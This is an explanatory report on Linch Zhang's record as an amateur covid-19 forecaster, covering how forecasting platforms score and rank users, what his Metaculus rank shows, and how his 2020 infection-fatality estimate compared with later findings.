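# Linch Zhang's record as an amateur forecaster

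## Zhang's rankings on three forecasting platforms and what they measure

Linch Zhang, who also publishes as Linchuan Zhang, is a researcher and grantmaker who took up forecasting as an amateur at the start of the covid-19 pandemic. Forecasters of this kind study a precise question, such as how many deaths a country will report by a certain date, and use their judgement to give probabilities for the possible answers. Forecasting platforms are websites that collect these probabilities from the public, score them when the outcome is known, and rank their users. At the end of June 2020, Zhang ranked 11th of more than 1,000 people on the covid-19 questions on Metaculus, one of these platforms.

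That figure comes from Zhang himself, as does most of what is public about his record. The main source is Zhang (2020), *I'm Linch Zhang, an amateur COVID-19 forecaster and generalist EA. AMA*, a question session he opened on 30 June 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. He had studied economics and mathematics and worked as a software engineer at Google, and he warned readers that he had very little training in epidemiology. Before he forecast seriously, he went to several forecasting meetups run by South Bay Effective Altruism and practised on a calibration game from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance happen. He also talked to Daniel Filan, a friend and Metaculus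 moderator, and to David Manheim, a superforecaster (a top performer certified by the company Good Judgment), before putting more and more time into forecasting. He began in early March 2020. By the summer he was also forecasting for his job, which he declined to discuss.

### How the platforms scored people

The common yardstick is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For N yes-or-no questions it is

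Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave the event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that question, and 0.64 if it fails to happen. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Some platforms add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these numbers and makes the worst possible score 2.

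In 2020, Metaculus ranked people by accumulated points rather than by Brier score. Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, likened the system to the karma users collect on a discussion forum. A newcomer more accurate than everyone else on the site would still need a long time to reach the top. Lewis was a user of a rival platform, but Metaculus has described its old points in much the same way. When it replaced them, it wrote that the new totals kept one of their most appealing properties: the more accurate predictions a user shares, the higher the score.

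Lewis used Good Judgment Open, the public site of Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research. The site shows each user's average Brier score alongside the median score of other people on the same questions and days. Its leaderboards for sets of questions use a different measure, the accuracy score. For each day a user has a live forecast, the site subtracts the median user's Brier score from that user's. It divides the sum of these differences by the number of days the question was open, so a negative result means the user was more accurate than the median. A forecast stays live until the user changes it.

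*A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) illustrates this with a small example. A question is open for two days and the answer turns out to be yes. Two people say 75% and two say 25%, and one person in each pair forecasts from the first day while the other joins on the second. On the doubled scale, 75% scores 0.125 a day against a median of 0.625. The early forecaster at 75% ends with −0.5 and the late one with −0.25, although they gave the same probability. At 25%, the early forecaster gets +0.5 and the late one +0.25. Schuler and colleagues object mainly to the scores at 25%, since an early mistake is more excusable than a late one. The scores at 75% matter more for reading a leaderboard, because someone who usually beats the crowd can double their credit by forecasting sooner.

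CSET Foretell was a pilot project on technology and security policy, started in 2020 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. CSET ran it on software from Cultivate Labs, which also supplies Good Judgment Open. Foretell later became INFER and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that its leaderboards generally also show the accuracy score. By November 2020, more than 500 Foretell forecasters had accuracy scores, on a total of 20 questions, according to *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020). From April 2021, Foretell had a new leaderboard for its second season as well as an all-time one. *Introducing Foretell Season 02* (Cultivate Labs, 2021) presented the new leaderboard as a chance for people who had taken "a few heavy hits" to start again.

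The Cultivate scoring rule has a subtler defect. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that it is not "proper", meaning that a forecaster with correct beliefs can sometimes score better by entering something else. Suppose, for example, that a question can stay open for two days but closes at once if the event happens, and that the event has a 50% chance of happening on the first day and no chance afterwards. If the event happens, the first day's forecast makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, the question stays open for the second day, and the first day's forecast makes up only half the score. An error in the first day's forecast therefore counts twice as much if the event happens, so the best entry that day is 67%, even though the true probability is 50%. It is hard to know how much this affected real leaderboards, but a high rank on these sites can partly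 reflect a good grasp of the scoring.

### What is known of Zhang's standing

Zhang opened his question session by writing that he was in the top 20, "currently #11", out of more than 1,000 people on Metaculus's covid-19 questions. A few hours later another user, Peter Hurford, asked what made him better than the 989 or more people below him. Zhang replied that he was outside the top 50 on Metaculus as a whole, and that in the site's smaller covid-19 tournaments he was below the top 20 in some and inside the top 10 in others. He offered what he called excuses, saying that he had joined only four months earlier and had skipped many of the questions in the tournaments where he placed low.

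This report has no rank or score for Zhang on Good Judgment Open or Foretell. In June 2020 he wrote that he did "fairly well" in other prediction tournaments, which he didn't name. The remark is very unlikely to refer to a settled position on Foretell, which had scored only 20 questions by that November. Two later biographies also give no ranking. Forethought's *Linch Zhang* lists him as a visiting scholar who is also a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund and writes a newsletter, *The Linchpin*. *Linchuan Zhang*, from Rethink Priorities, the research organisation where he used to work, lists articles on the uses of forecasting.

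In April 2021 Foretell invited 50 people to be Pro Forecasters, who received training and monthly pay and worked at least ten hours a month. Pineda (2021) explained in *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* that most had taken part extensively in the first season and scored highly on at least ten questions, but the organisers kept a few places for people with high ranks on sites such as Metaculus. Zhang's covid-19 rank might have qualified him for one of these places, but Pineda names no members, so the article does not show whether he joined.

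For comparison, the forecasting group Samotsvety publishes the average Brier scores its members earned on Good Judgment Open, next to the median score for the questions each member answered. The figures below are from May 2023 and use the doubled scale.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Median on the same questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misha Yagudin | 0.185 | 0.275 | 0.67 |
| Vidur Kapur | 0.276 | 0.372 | 0.74 |
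| @belikewater | 0.208 | 0.253 | 0.82 |

Kapur's raw score is the worst of the three, and about equal to the median forecaster's score on Yagudin's questions. But Kapur answered harder questions, or at least ones on which everybody did worse, and beat the median there by a wider margin than @belikewater did elsewhere. We could therefore learn little from a raw Brier score for Zhang without the median score on the same questions. With both, we could tell whether he beat the typical forecaster and roughly by how much.

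Lewis points out that a forecaster's margin over the median depends on which questions they pick, because political questions on Good Judgment Open tend to attract weaker forecasters than technical ones. Self-published rankings also need checking against the platforms. Samotsvety lists its three team members as 5th, 6th and 7th individually on Foretell in 2020, but elsewhere credits one of them, Eli Lifland, with first place in season one. The rankings may come from different leaderboards, or from the same one at different dates.

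### Why 11th place is a poor guide to who is better

Zhang told Hurford that he did not believe he was better than everyone ranked below him and would not be surprised to be better than some people ranked above him. His main reason was a lack of evidence. He wrote that the differences near the top come down to things like having given an event a 90% chance when others gave it 80%.

That example is enough for a calculation. Suppose a class of events truly happens 90% of the time, and two people forecast all of them, one always saying 90% and the other always 80%. These are their Brier scores on a single question, on the ordinary scale:

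| | Event happens (90% of the time) | Event does not happen (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Says 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Says 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Advantage of saying 90% | 0.03 | −0.17 |

The better forecaster's advantage on any one question is 0.03 with probability 0.9 and −0.17 with probability 0.1. The average advantage is therefore 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.01 a question, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.06/√n, so it takes 144 questions for the 0.01 advantage to be twice the standard error.

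The largest early covid-19 tournament on Metaculus, the first Li Wenliang tournament, ran from late February to early June 2020 and had about 52 questions. With 52 questions of this sort, the person saying 80% comes out ahead if eight or more of the events fail to happen, which is about 14% of the time. Someone in 11th place has dozens of close competitors, so even at that error rate some of them are probably in the wrong order. A consistent gap of ten percentage points is also large for people who are all good at forecasting. If the gap is five points, so that the weaker forecaster says 85%, the number of questions needed rises to 576.

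The figure of 144 questions depends little on the use of the Brier score. Under a logarithmic score, one of the measures covered in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and the same pair would need about 176 questions. The yes-or-no format matters more. Metaculus also asks people for whole distributions over a number, such as a death count, and one such question can reveal more about skill than one yes-or-no question. So 144 is only a rough estimate of how many questions are needed. Zhang doesn't say how many questions his own rank is based on.

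The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and covid-19 questions were not. Zhang wrote that being right on one often rests on a "bet" that is loosely correlated with being right on another. For example, a person who expected lockdowns to work would be right or wrong about several countries at once. If the forecaster's advantage on any two questions has a correlation of just 0.05, then 52 questions carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that number above 20. Real questions are not all equally correlated, and nobody seems to have measured how correlated these were, but adding more questions about the same pandemic helps less than it appears to.

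Lewis had seen this volatility in his own results on Good Judgment Open, where he ranked in the top 0.1% on one set of questions and well below average on another. In the good set, his forecasts were closer to the outcome than the crowd's on all dozen questions. He often said 20% where the crowd said 40%, and none of those events happened. He attributed this partly to luck, even if his 20% was correct. Twelve independent events with a true chance of 20% each would all fail to happen only about 7% of the time.

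Metaculus's ranking also mixed accuracy with activity, as Zhang pointed out. He thought people who had answered fewer than ten covid-19 questions might be "actually amazing forecasters" who had moved to another site. He explained his own position first by saying that he had probably answered more questions than most people below him and had updated faster. He noted that some people in the top 10 forecast every question on the site. His own activity was already dropping. In early July he had a backlog of forecasts, the oldest untouched for more than 30 days. By September, he said, he was updating most questions only every three to six weeks and his score had slipped, though he thought his judgement had improved in some ways over those months.

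Zhang maintained that all leaderboards have to work like this, since otherwise overconfident people who were right on a few questions would fill the top ten. Lewis agrees that this is a danger, because the best scores on a single question typically go to people who bet 0% or 100% on the day it opened and got lucky. Zhang's claim still seems too strong, since a platform can rank people on average accuracy and leave out anyone with too few questions. Foretell did something close to this when it set a minimum of ten scored questions for its Pro Forecasters. Such a ranking gives people less reason to keep contributing, however, and Lewis thinks a steady, fairly good contributor has typically done more for a platform than a brilliant one who leaves after proving a point.

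Zhang could also choose which leaderboard to quote. He called this a "garden of forking paths", a statistician's phrase for the many small choices that can lead an analyst to a flattering result. He could truthfully cite 11th place on covid-19 questions, a top-ten place in one small tournament, or a position outside the top 50 overall. "But you only get so many excuses", he wrote of his explanations for the lower ranks. Lewis warns especially against counting a person's best finishes, because overconfidence produces more of them, along with more disasters that nobody lists. It helps that Zhang published his worse placings himself, within a day, in the same thread.

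Zhang still considered rankings useful, calling them "an okay proxy for minimal competence." As a rule of thumb, he suggested being wary of forecasters below the 50th percentile in the field they are forecasting, and perhaps of those below the 90th, unless there are strong reasons to think otherwise. For comparing experts, he trusted the opinion of their peers more than rankings. He recalled the poker player Liv Boeree telling him, roughly, that professionals judge skill by the respect of other professionals because winnings depend so much on luck. He guessed that amateur forecasters had a fair amount of respect for his own views, though this is again his own report. He claimed at least moderate confidence that he was somewhat above average at predicting a new pandemic a few months out. His best guess was that his rank reflected more skill than that, and that a good part of that skill would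 carry over to other subjects.

Other research supports taking rankings seriously in this looser way. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) cites a growing body of research in which people with very accurate records tend to keep them, so a good record is not all luck. Large differences between forecasters are also easier to detect than small ones. Telling a forecaster who rightly says 90% from one who says 70% takes only 36 independent questions, a quarter of the number needed when the second forecaster says 80%. Zhang's rank of eleventh out of more than 1,000 is well above his 90th-percentile line, even if many of the people below him had answered only a handful of questions. The rank is reasonable evidence that he was a competent forecaster of covid-19 in the spring of 2020, but very weak evidence that he was better than the person ranked 30th.

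## His covid-19 forecasts of 2020 and how they turned out

The forecast Zhang explained most fully was his estimate of covid-19's infection fatality ratio (IFR), the share of all infected people, diagnosed or not, who die of the disease. In a document from about May 2020, he predicted that the global IFR would be about 1.1% by the end of the year, with a 50% chance that it would fall between 0.85% and 1.6%. He knew this was high, noting that the median forecast was 0.8% on Metaculus and 0.5% on Foretold, a different site from CSET Foretell. The true figure was probably less than half his estimate.

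The document is unsigned, so its attribution to Zhang is an inference. The best evidence is that it links to a post on his Twitter account. It is also written for other amateur forecasters and based on a Metaculus question. In his July 2020 question session, Zhang said he had read pretty much every halfway decent paper he could find on covid-19 fatality rates, which is consistent with the document's detailed criticism of several such papers. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist julian (2020) argued against lockdowns in low-income countries. A commenter there gave about 1.1% as a realistic global IFR and linked to a "preliminary document" meant for amateur forecasters, presumably this one. Zhang very likely wrote the document, and the rest of this section assumes he did.

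### How he reached 1.1%

Zhang started from a preprint of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. Meyerowitz-Katz and Merone (2020) later published it as *A systematic review and meta-analysis of published research data on COVID-19*. He read the preprint as estimating an infection fatality rate (IFR) of around 0.75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 1.01%.

Zhang thought this estimate was too low, partly because estimates kept rising. Of the seven April studies in the meta-analysis, three had central estimates above 1%. Pooling makes sense if the current average is the best guess of later estimates, meaning that past rises don't help predict the next change. Zhang doubted that, and complained that the preprint gave older, lower estimates the same weight as newer ones.

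He also thought the early data came from unusually healthy places. Cities with good hospitals and records produce good studies, and a new virus reaches well-connected cities early. He noted that life expectancy in Wuhan was 81.1 years, 4.6 years more than in the rest of China and higher than in the United States. New York City's adult obesity rate was 22%, compared with 39.8% for the whole country. Researchers who extrapolated from such places would therefore tend to underestimate deaths elsewhere.

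Zhang thought the usual corrections made this worse, because researchers adjusted for people in Lombardy being older than people in sub-Saharan Africa, but not for their being healthier. He singled out a report from Imperial College London that assumed medical care everywhere was similar to China's. The report warned that this might make its figures too low for some poorer countries, but Zhang still saw people cite them uncritically. He similarly complained that forecasters who assumed a typical delay of 12 to 20 days from first symptoms to death would miss patients who died much later.

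Zhang suspected the media of a milder bias, towards low death rates. He wrote that everybody talked about South Korea when deaths there were about 0.6% of confirmed cases. The share later passed 2%, apparently because people who had already tested positive went on to die, and people began talking about Iceland instead. He thought a steady supply of low numbers could still influence researchers' judgement, though he didn't think they made the mistake of relying directly on bad press reports.

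He estimated the global IFR by taking the IFR of New York City, which was well studied, and scaling it by the crude death rate, the share of a population that dies of any cause in a year. He assumed that covid-19 raises everyone's risk of death by roughly the same factor, so a population with twice the crude death rate should also have twice the IFR. Unlike an adjustment for age alone, this method also accounts for differences in health.

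| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| IFR in New York City | 0.95% |
| Crude death rate in New York City, 2017 | 0.546% |
| Crude death rate worldwide | 0.77% |
| Worldwide rate without deaths of children under five | about 0.67% |
| Worldwide rate divided by New York's | about 1.22 |
| Implied global IFR | about 1.16% |

He excluded children under five because many die of other causes but almost none die of covid-19. The last row multiplies his New York figure by his ratio, a step he did not write out. He then judged that "the balance of factors" pointed to about 1.25%, but did not show how he got from the New York calculation to that figure. Presumably he based the difference on the other arguments.

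Finally, he lowered his estimate from 1.25% to 1.1%, because he was very uncertain and the estimates he had seen from others were generally lower. He was wary of copying other forecasters, and this change moved him only a third of the way to the Metaculus median and a fifth of the way to Foretold's.

On 29 June 2020, the day before he opened his question session, Zhang added a note at the top: "I am no longer confident in this". He wrote this because different groups of people were now catching the virus, new mutations might matter clinically, and there might be fairly significant treatments. He had not had time to vet the last two reasons. He did not give a new estimate to replace the 1.1% he had forecast in the spring.

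### How the estimate compares with later figures

Zhang took his definition of the IFR from Metaculus question 3755, on the ratio of deaths to estimated infections by the end of 2020. Metaculus described the target as the best estimate available before 2021. The answer therefore depended on the research published by then, which still relied on the well-studied places he had complained about, and it could differ from what later research supports. Metaculus's resolution of the question is unconfirmed, so Zhang's score on it is unknown.

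Two other Metaculus questions allow a rough check. Metaculus' *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020) resolved at 5.08 million deaths before 2021. Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred before 2021* (2020) resolved above its upper limit of 1 billion. Dividing deaths by infections gives an IFR of at most 0.51%. For Zhang's 1.1% to be right, covid-19 would have had to kill more than 11 million people in 2020, and even the bottom of his 50% interval would require 8.5 million deaths. The 0.51% limit is inexact because both totals are retrospective estimates and some people who caught the virus in December died in January, but these errors would have to be very large for the forecast to be right.

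The Metaculus crowd expected far fewer deaths (a median of 2.04 million) and infections (331 million, on a question that closed in March 2020) than occurred. Deaths exceeded the forecast despite the low infection fatality rate because the disease infected so many more people than expected.

Peer-reviewed work supports the same conclusion. The COVID-19 Forecasting Team (2022), in *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography*, matched antibody surveys to estimates of total covid-19 deaths and modelled the IFR in 190 countries and territories. In the median country it was 0.466% in mid-April 2020 and 0.314% on 1 January 2021. These medians give Monaco the same weight as India, so neither is a global IFR. Still, 1.1% is above the 75th percentile of countries on both dates (0.840% and 0.551%). That figure would have suited rich countries with older populations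 better. For July 2020, the team estimated an IFR of 1.75% in Japan and 1.71% in Spain.

A 50% interval should miss half the time, so one miss doesn't prove bad calibration. It is more telling that Zhang called an IFR of 0.2% or 0.3% "very dubious", since the median country was at about that level by the end of the year. Both crowds' estimates were closer than his, especially Foretold's. Adjusting towards other people's estimates moved his forecast in the right direction, but even the Metaculus median was well above 0.51%.

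### Which of his assumptions held

Zhang listed the assumptions his estimate depended on, and two of them held up fairly well. He had assumed that no treatment in wide use by the end of 2020 would cut the IFR by more than a third. The COVID-19 Forecasting Team found that the median IFR fell by 33% over about eight months and took this as a sign that treatment had improved. He had also thought it unlikely that mutations would change the fatality rate in 2020, and the team says its study period, which ended on 1 January 2021, came before variants evolved widely. Reducing 1.1% by a third gives 0.73%, so better treatment cannot explain all of his error.

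New York City's own data to mid-July 2020 implied an IFR of 1% or a little more, so the New York figure was not the main problem either. The remaining possibilities are the extrapolation from New York to the world and the assumption that covid-19 deaths scale with deaths from all causes.

This holds only loosely across ages. The team's IFR is 0.057% at age 30, 1.0% at 60 and 20.3% at 90, a roughly 350-fold rise. In the United States, the yearly risk of dying from any cause rises only about a hundredfold between 30 and 90. Covid-19 deaths are therefore more concentrated among the old than deaths from other causes. If a country has a high crude death rate because many people die in their thirties and forties, Zhang's method overestimates its IFR.

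The fit is also poor across countries. Zhang noted that crude death rates differ about tenfold between the United Arab Emirates (0.143%) and Ukraine (1.45%). If IFRs were proportional to them, New York's ratio would imply about 0.25% for the Emirates and 2.5% for Ukraine. But the team found that IFRs varied more than thirtyfold worldwide. Age structure accounted for 74% of the variation among the 39 countries where the team tested this, although Zhang had written that people "vastly overestimate" its effects. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia generally had the lowest IFRs, even after adjustment for age. Zhang had expected poor health and weak hospitals to cancel out the advantage of youth, in which case these countries should not have had the lowest IFRs.

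Other researchers give him more support. Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues found that people in developing countries were about twice as likely to die of an infection as people of the same age in high-income countries. But IFRs for whole populations were similar, because worse access to healthcare and more infections among the old roughly offset the younger age structure in developing countries. Lonni Besançon explains in *COVID roughly twice as deadly in poorer countries* that the team used 62 studies from 25 developing countries, from before vaccines were common there. They also corrected for deaths missing from official counts, since undercounting varied greatly from place to place.

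The two teams may disagree partly because they looked at different countries. Latin America does badly in the COVID-19 Forecasting Team's results too, with Peru having the highest age-adjusted IFR in the world and Mexico the fifth highest. The commenter on julian's post also used a Latin American case, the Ecuadorian province of Guayas, which had about 11,561 excess deaths by mid-April 2020 in a population the commenter put at 3 million. That is 0.39% of the population, so the IFR was at least that high even if everyone in the province had been infected. Ecuador's median age was only 27.9, so a young population did not guarantee a very low IFR. But Guayas drew attention because so many people had died there, which makes it a poor guide to the average developing country.

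Zhang's complaint about one-sided corrections also looks sound. Later in 2020, the Center for Global Development's *Predicting COVID-19 Infection Fatality Rates Around the World* estimated IFRs for 187 countries, accounting for other illnesses and the strength of health systems as well as age. Its figures for many developing countries were higher than Imperial College's, sometimes much higher. But his own figure was too high. A global IFR of 1.16% would have to be 22% above New York's, and even the finding that rich and poor countries have similar IFRs doesn't support a gap that large.

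### What he thought drove the spread

During the question session, Ryan Carey asked Zhang how much climate, behaviour and seroprevalence each mattered for the spread of covid-19. Seroprevalence normally means the share of people with antibodies, but Zhang used it for the number currently infected and infectious. For forecasts a few weeks ahead, he was about 90% confident that broad facts such as how many people had the virus and how fast that number was growing were the most predictive. For forecasts two months or more ahead, he was about 85% confident that behaviour, including government measures and people's own caution, mattered most of the three.

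He based the second claim on a comparison of Latin America with East Asia. East Asia began with far more infections, and he thought the two regions did not differ much in wealth, household size or season in March and April. By the end of April, East Asia was doing much better. This comparison is suggestive, but the regions differ in other ways, and Zhang himself mentioned population density and governments' ability to carry out their plans as other influences.

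He was less sure about the effect of the seasons, writing that he had tried to study the question and "got pretty confused". His best guess was that seasonality could cut Rt, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect at a given time, by about 25%. That is enough to take Rt from 1.2, where an outbreak grows, to 0.9, where it shrinks. The effect also compounds. If each round of infection takes five days, two months contain about 12 rounds, and the last would have about 3% of the infections it would otherwise have had (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03). Zhang thought seasonality might well outweigh a single measure such as closing universities, but he would have been very surprised if it outweighed all changes in behaviour together. He added that some of the seasonal effect works through behaviour, since schools open in autumn and people meet in different places in winter.

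The timing of confirmed COVID-19 cases in 2020 fits a seasonal effect. Metaculus' *How many new cases of COVID-19 in the 4th quarter of 2020* (2020) resolved at 47.6 million, and isinlor's *How many infections of COVID-19 confirmed by testing will be reported before 2021* (2020) resolved at 81.5 million for all cases up to the end of 2020. So 58% of the confirmed cases came in the last three months, as the populous northern hemisphere moved into winter. But testing had expanded by then and many people had tired of restrictions, so these totals don't show whether 25% was a good guess. His 90% and 85% are also hard to score because he never said what result would count against him. A forecasting platform would have required question operationalization, which means turning a vague uncertainty into a question that can be resolved.

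### The misses he admitted

In the same session, Zhang volunteered that he had also been wrong about Japan and "plausibly Pakistan". He gave them as examples of the failure of an outside view, which is an estimate based on how similar cases have turned out. If 20 countries' epidemics had followed a certain curve, he would expect the next country's to do the same. He gave almost no weight to people's claims that their own country would be different, since people in many countries say that. He didn't say what he had predicted for either country or how far off he was.

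His third example was the US jobs figures for May 2020, which showed a recovery in employment. Most professional economists had also expected further losses that month, so his error was a common one. But Zhang said he did much worse than even he had expected on the few occasions when he tried to forecast economic indicators, and in July he was still confused about why the S&P 500 share index was so high.

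## How he says he makes a forecast

Zhang never set out his method in one place. In the July 2020 question session, alexrjl asked about his typical workflow, including how long he spent on first forecasts and on updates. Peter Hurford and Emanuele Ascani asked how much time he spent on forecasting, and jamestitchener asked about his process for tackling a forecast. Zhang did not answer these questions. His replies to other people cover most of the work, from choosing a question to reviewing a mistake, but he never said that he followed the same steps each time.

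### From a question to a number

Zhang preferred questions that he had a good chance of mastering. He liked forecasting covid-19 two to eight weeks ahead more than forecasting geopolitics over years or technology over decades, and he avoided elections and financial markets. He took the same approach to games, spending most of his practice in Beat Saber, a rhythm game, on getting very high scores on the easier songs. He called his reluctance to jump into harder problems "something of a character flaw", but it let him work up to them. By July he was more confident about forecasting covid-19 several months ahead. His choice of questions also affects what his rank means, because it is easier to stand out on questions that fewer strong forecasters care about.

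He also learned faster from short questions, because he could often form an opinion in under 30 minutes, or under three if he knew the subject, and check it within days. He thought the first months of the pandemic were close to ideal for learning, because true and easily understood facts were mixed with many false claims and surprisingly few people were competing to sort them out. He mainly advised beginners to make many forecasts, on questions as close as possible to the ones they cared about, and check how they did. He had practised mostly on Metaculus's live covid-19 questions. He suspected that practice and training explained more than 60% of the differences in forecasters' success, though he also thought his years of arguing online had given him a head start.

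At his peak, around late April and early May 2020, he was following about 20 countries, including their policies and the ambiguities in their data. Such ambiguities could determine how a question resolved. Sempere (2020), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, quotes a tweet by Zhang about a question that Metaculus had set to resolve at 4 pm on a Sunday. Many forecasters correctly guessed that Sunday's data would arrive late, so they based their forecasts on the question's literal wording rather than its intent. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous.

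Zhang called his level of attention "really extreme" and gave it up when it became too much. He also doubted how much it had helped. He listed knowing more facts about covid-19 last among the reasons for his high rank, and he thought people exaggerated the value of such knowledge.

He often relied on an outside view, such as the course of the epidemic in countries that had caught it earlier. Sometimes this meant trusting a simple model because models of that kind had predicted better than both the experts and his own more complicated ones. In *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, written that October, Linch (2020) said he often found it difficult to come up with good outside views that fitted the situation and to balance them against each other. For his IFR estimate, for example, the pooled studies and his comparison with New York gave quite different figures. People in his circles,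 he wrote, thought that outside views were easy to come by, and that the hard parts were forming original inside views, which are estimates drawn from the particulars of the case, and weighing the two kinds of view.

To calculate a forecast, Zhang was often satisfied with a few notes in a Google Doc and a simple calculator. He thought the people ranked above him were more inclined to build simple mathematical models in spreadsheets or in tools such as Guesstimate, which does arithmetic with uncertain quantities.

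Zhang claimed an unusually fine sense of probability when choosing his final number. To him, 17% felt very different from 20%, because he thought of them as odds of 1:5 and 1:4. If the true chance is one in six, forecasting 20% instead of 17% worsens the ordinary Brier score by an average of only 0.001. Telling 17% from 20% would take 2,000 questions, by the same method that gave 144 for telling 90% from 80%. Zhang admitted that his claim might be arrogance, since he could test it only in calibration games, not on real forecasts.

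In October, Linch argued that much of good thinking consists of using slow, deliberate reasoning to train one's first impressions. He cited a psychology study in which people who did well on a test of reflective thinking also gave better answers when they had no time to reflect, though he warned that the result might not replicate.

### What a jumpy forecast reveals

Zhang advised forecasters to notice how much new information changes their estimates. He wrote that if someone goes from 20% to 80%, back to 20%, up to 75% and down to 40% in one day, they probably didn't really believe the first 20%.

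A short calculation supports him. Suppose the 20% takes proper account of everything the person knows. The chance that their estimate will later reach 80% is then at most 20/80, or 25%. If it were any higher, the average of their future estimates would be above 20%, and they should have started higher. By the same reasoning, the chance is at most 25% for the fall back to 20%, 27% for the rise to 75%, and 42% for the drop to 40%. Multiplying these gives a chance of at most 0.7% for the whole run. The person much more likely had poor grounds for the 20% or overreacted to each piece of news.

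Zhang's remedy was to stay closer to the "naive prior", the estimate one would give before looking at the details. But he also thought that someone whose forecasts hardly move may be demanding too much evidence before changing their mind.

### Whether activity predicts accuracy

Zhang credited his rank partly to answering more questions and updating faster than most people below him, and partly to caring about his score. He said he was competitive and thought about his mistakes much more than most forecasters did, while others only wanted a public record of their predictions or practice at being wrong. He suspected that many of the rest were wildly overconfident. He was wary of "strong opinions, held lightly", which he associated with Silicon Valley and which meant believing strongly in a very specific model until someone finds a hole in it. He thought this attitude might be good for designing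 software but bad for producing probabilities.

Zhang guessed that the people ranked above him had more experience, in some cases five years or more, and usually forecast more questions. By May and June they were also updating their forecasts faster than he did. JGalt seemed to have read all the news before anyone else. Lukas Gloor and Pablo Stafforini plausibly had a better grasp of what caused what in the pandemic. datscilly broke questions down more cleanly and deliberately avoided updating on irrelevant information. Zhang based these impressions on public comments and some private conversations, and he found it much harder to tell what the quieter high scorers were doing.

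To support his emphasis on activity, he wrote that the academic literature had consistently found it to be one of the strongest predictors of accuracy, and often the strongest. Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both of the tournament's first two years and made at least 30 predictions. Participants could choose from 199 questions, mostly on world politics and economics, and tried 121 on average.

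Accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of forecasts a person made per question (0.49) than with anything else the team measured, including time spent deliberating (0.30) and intelligence (0.22). The number of questions a person tried had no significant relationship with accuracy. Frequent updaters were no more accurate than others when the team scored only first forecasts, so they did better because they kept going back to the question as new information came in.

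In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) extended this to all four years, with 515 people who worked alone and 481 questions. They measured each person's habits on half of their questions and accuracy on the other half. Frequent updating was again unrelated to the accuracy of first forecasts, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of last ones. The size of the updates also mattered. The table splits people at the median on update frequency and size, and gives their Brier scores on the doubled scale.

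| Typical updates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update shrunk, the last forecasts were up to 4% worse, so simply making smaller updates doesn't help. People who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Visiting the site regularly wasn't enough either, since people who often re-entered the same probability were slightly less accurate than others.

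So the research supports Zhang on updating but not on answering more questions. Both would have raised his rank, because Metaculus's points directly rewarded activity, but only updating is a sign of accuracy. The evidence on updating may not apply to someone as active as he was in the spring. The average person in the larger study made two forecasts per question. Superforecasters made about five, and among them the link between frequency and accuracy was no longer significant. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold in fields where large shifts are far more common than in world politics, and the early pandemic may have been such a field.

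Updating is also hard to separate from motivation, since people who update often also read more news. The best evidence that habits matter comes from an experiment within the tournament. The organisers gave a random half of the forecasters about an hour of training. The trained group was more accurate and made 12% smaller updates on average. The team estimated that the smaller updates accounted for 29% of the benefit, though with a wide margin of error (9% to 55%).

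### Why he resisted other people's forecasts

Thomas Kwa asked what Zhang did when a much stronger forecaster, or the median of a prediction market, disagreed with him. Zhang replied that, as a forecaster, he was mostly opposed to updating strongly, or "arguably at all", on other people's predictions. He worried about information cascades, in which people copy one another until their predictions contain little independent information.

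Even partial copying can make an average forecast much less reliable. Suppose ten people have independent, equally good estimates, and a site publishes the average. If the first person enters their own estimate and the other nine each move halfway towards it, the first person's original estimate gets 55% of the weight in the average and each of the others gets only 5%. The average is then about as reliable as that of three independent people. But copying improves each of the nine people's own forecasts, so a scoring system that rewards individual accuracy encourages it.

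Zhang's refusal to defer to others applied to his role as a forecaster. He said he might present the broader community's view or highlight particular experts when making a practical decision himself or representing forecasters to decision-makers. He also deferred on whole subjects. He had put off thinking seriously about the 2020 US election because he believed the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had "got this", and he expected to stop forecasting any class of questions that other people were obviously better at. Staying out let him rely on the experts without repeating their view in the crowd's forecast.

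He thought Kwa's situation was rare in any case. When he looked into an expert's statement that seemed wildly wrong, he often found that it was days or weeks old. He had seen newer evidence since then, and presumably the expert had too.

His IFR estimate is not fully consistent with this policy, because he had lowered it partly in response to other people's lower estimates. The reduction was modest, so he could say that he had not updated "strongly" on their predictions, but a larger one would have improved the estimate more.

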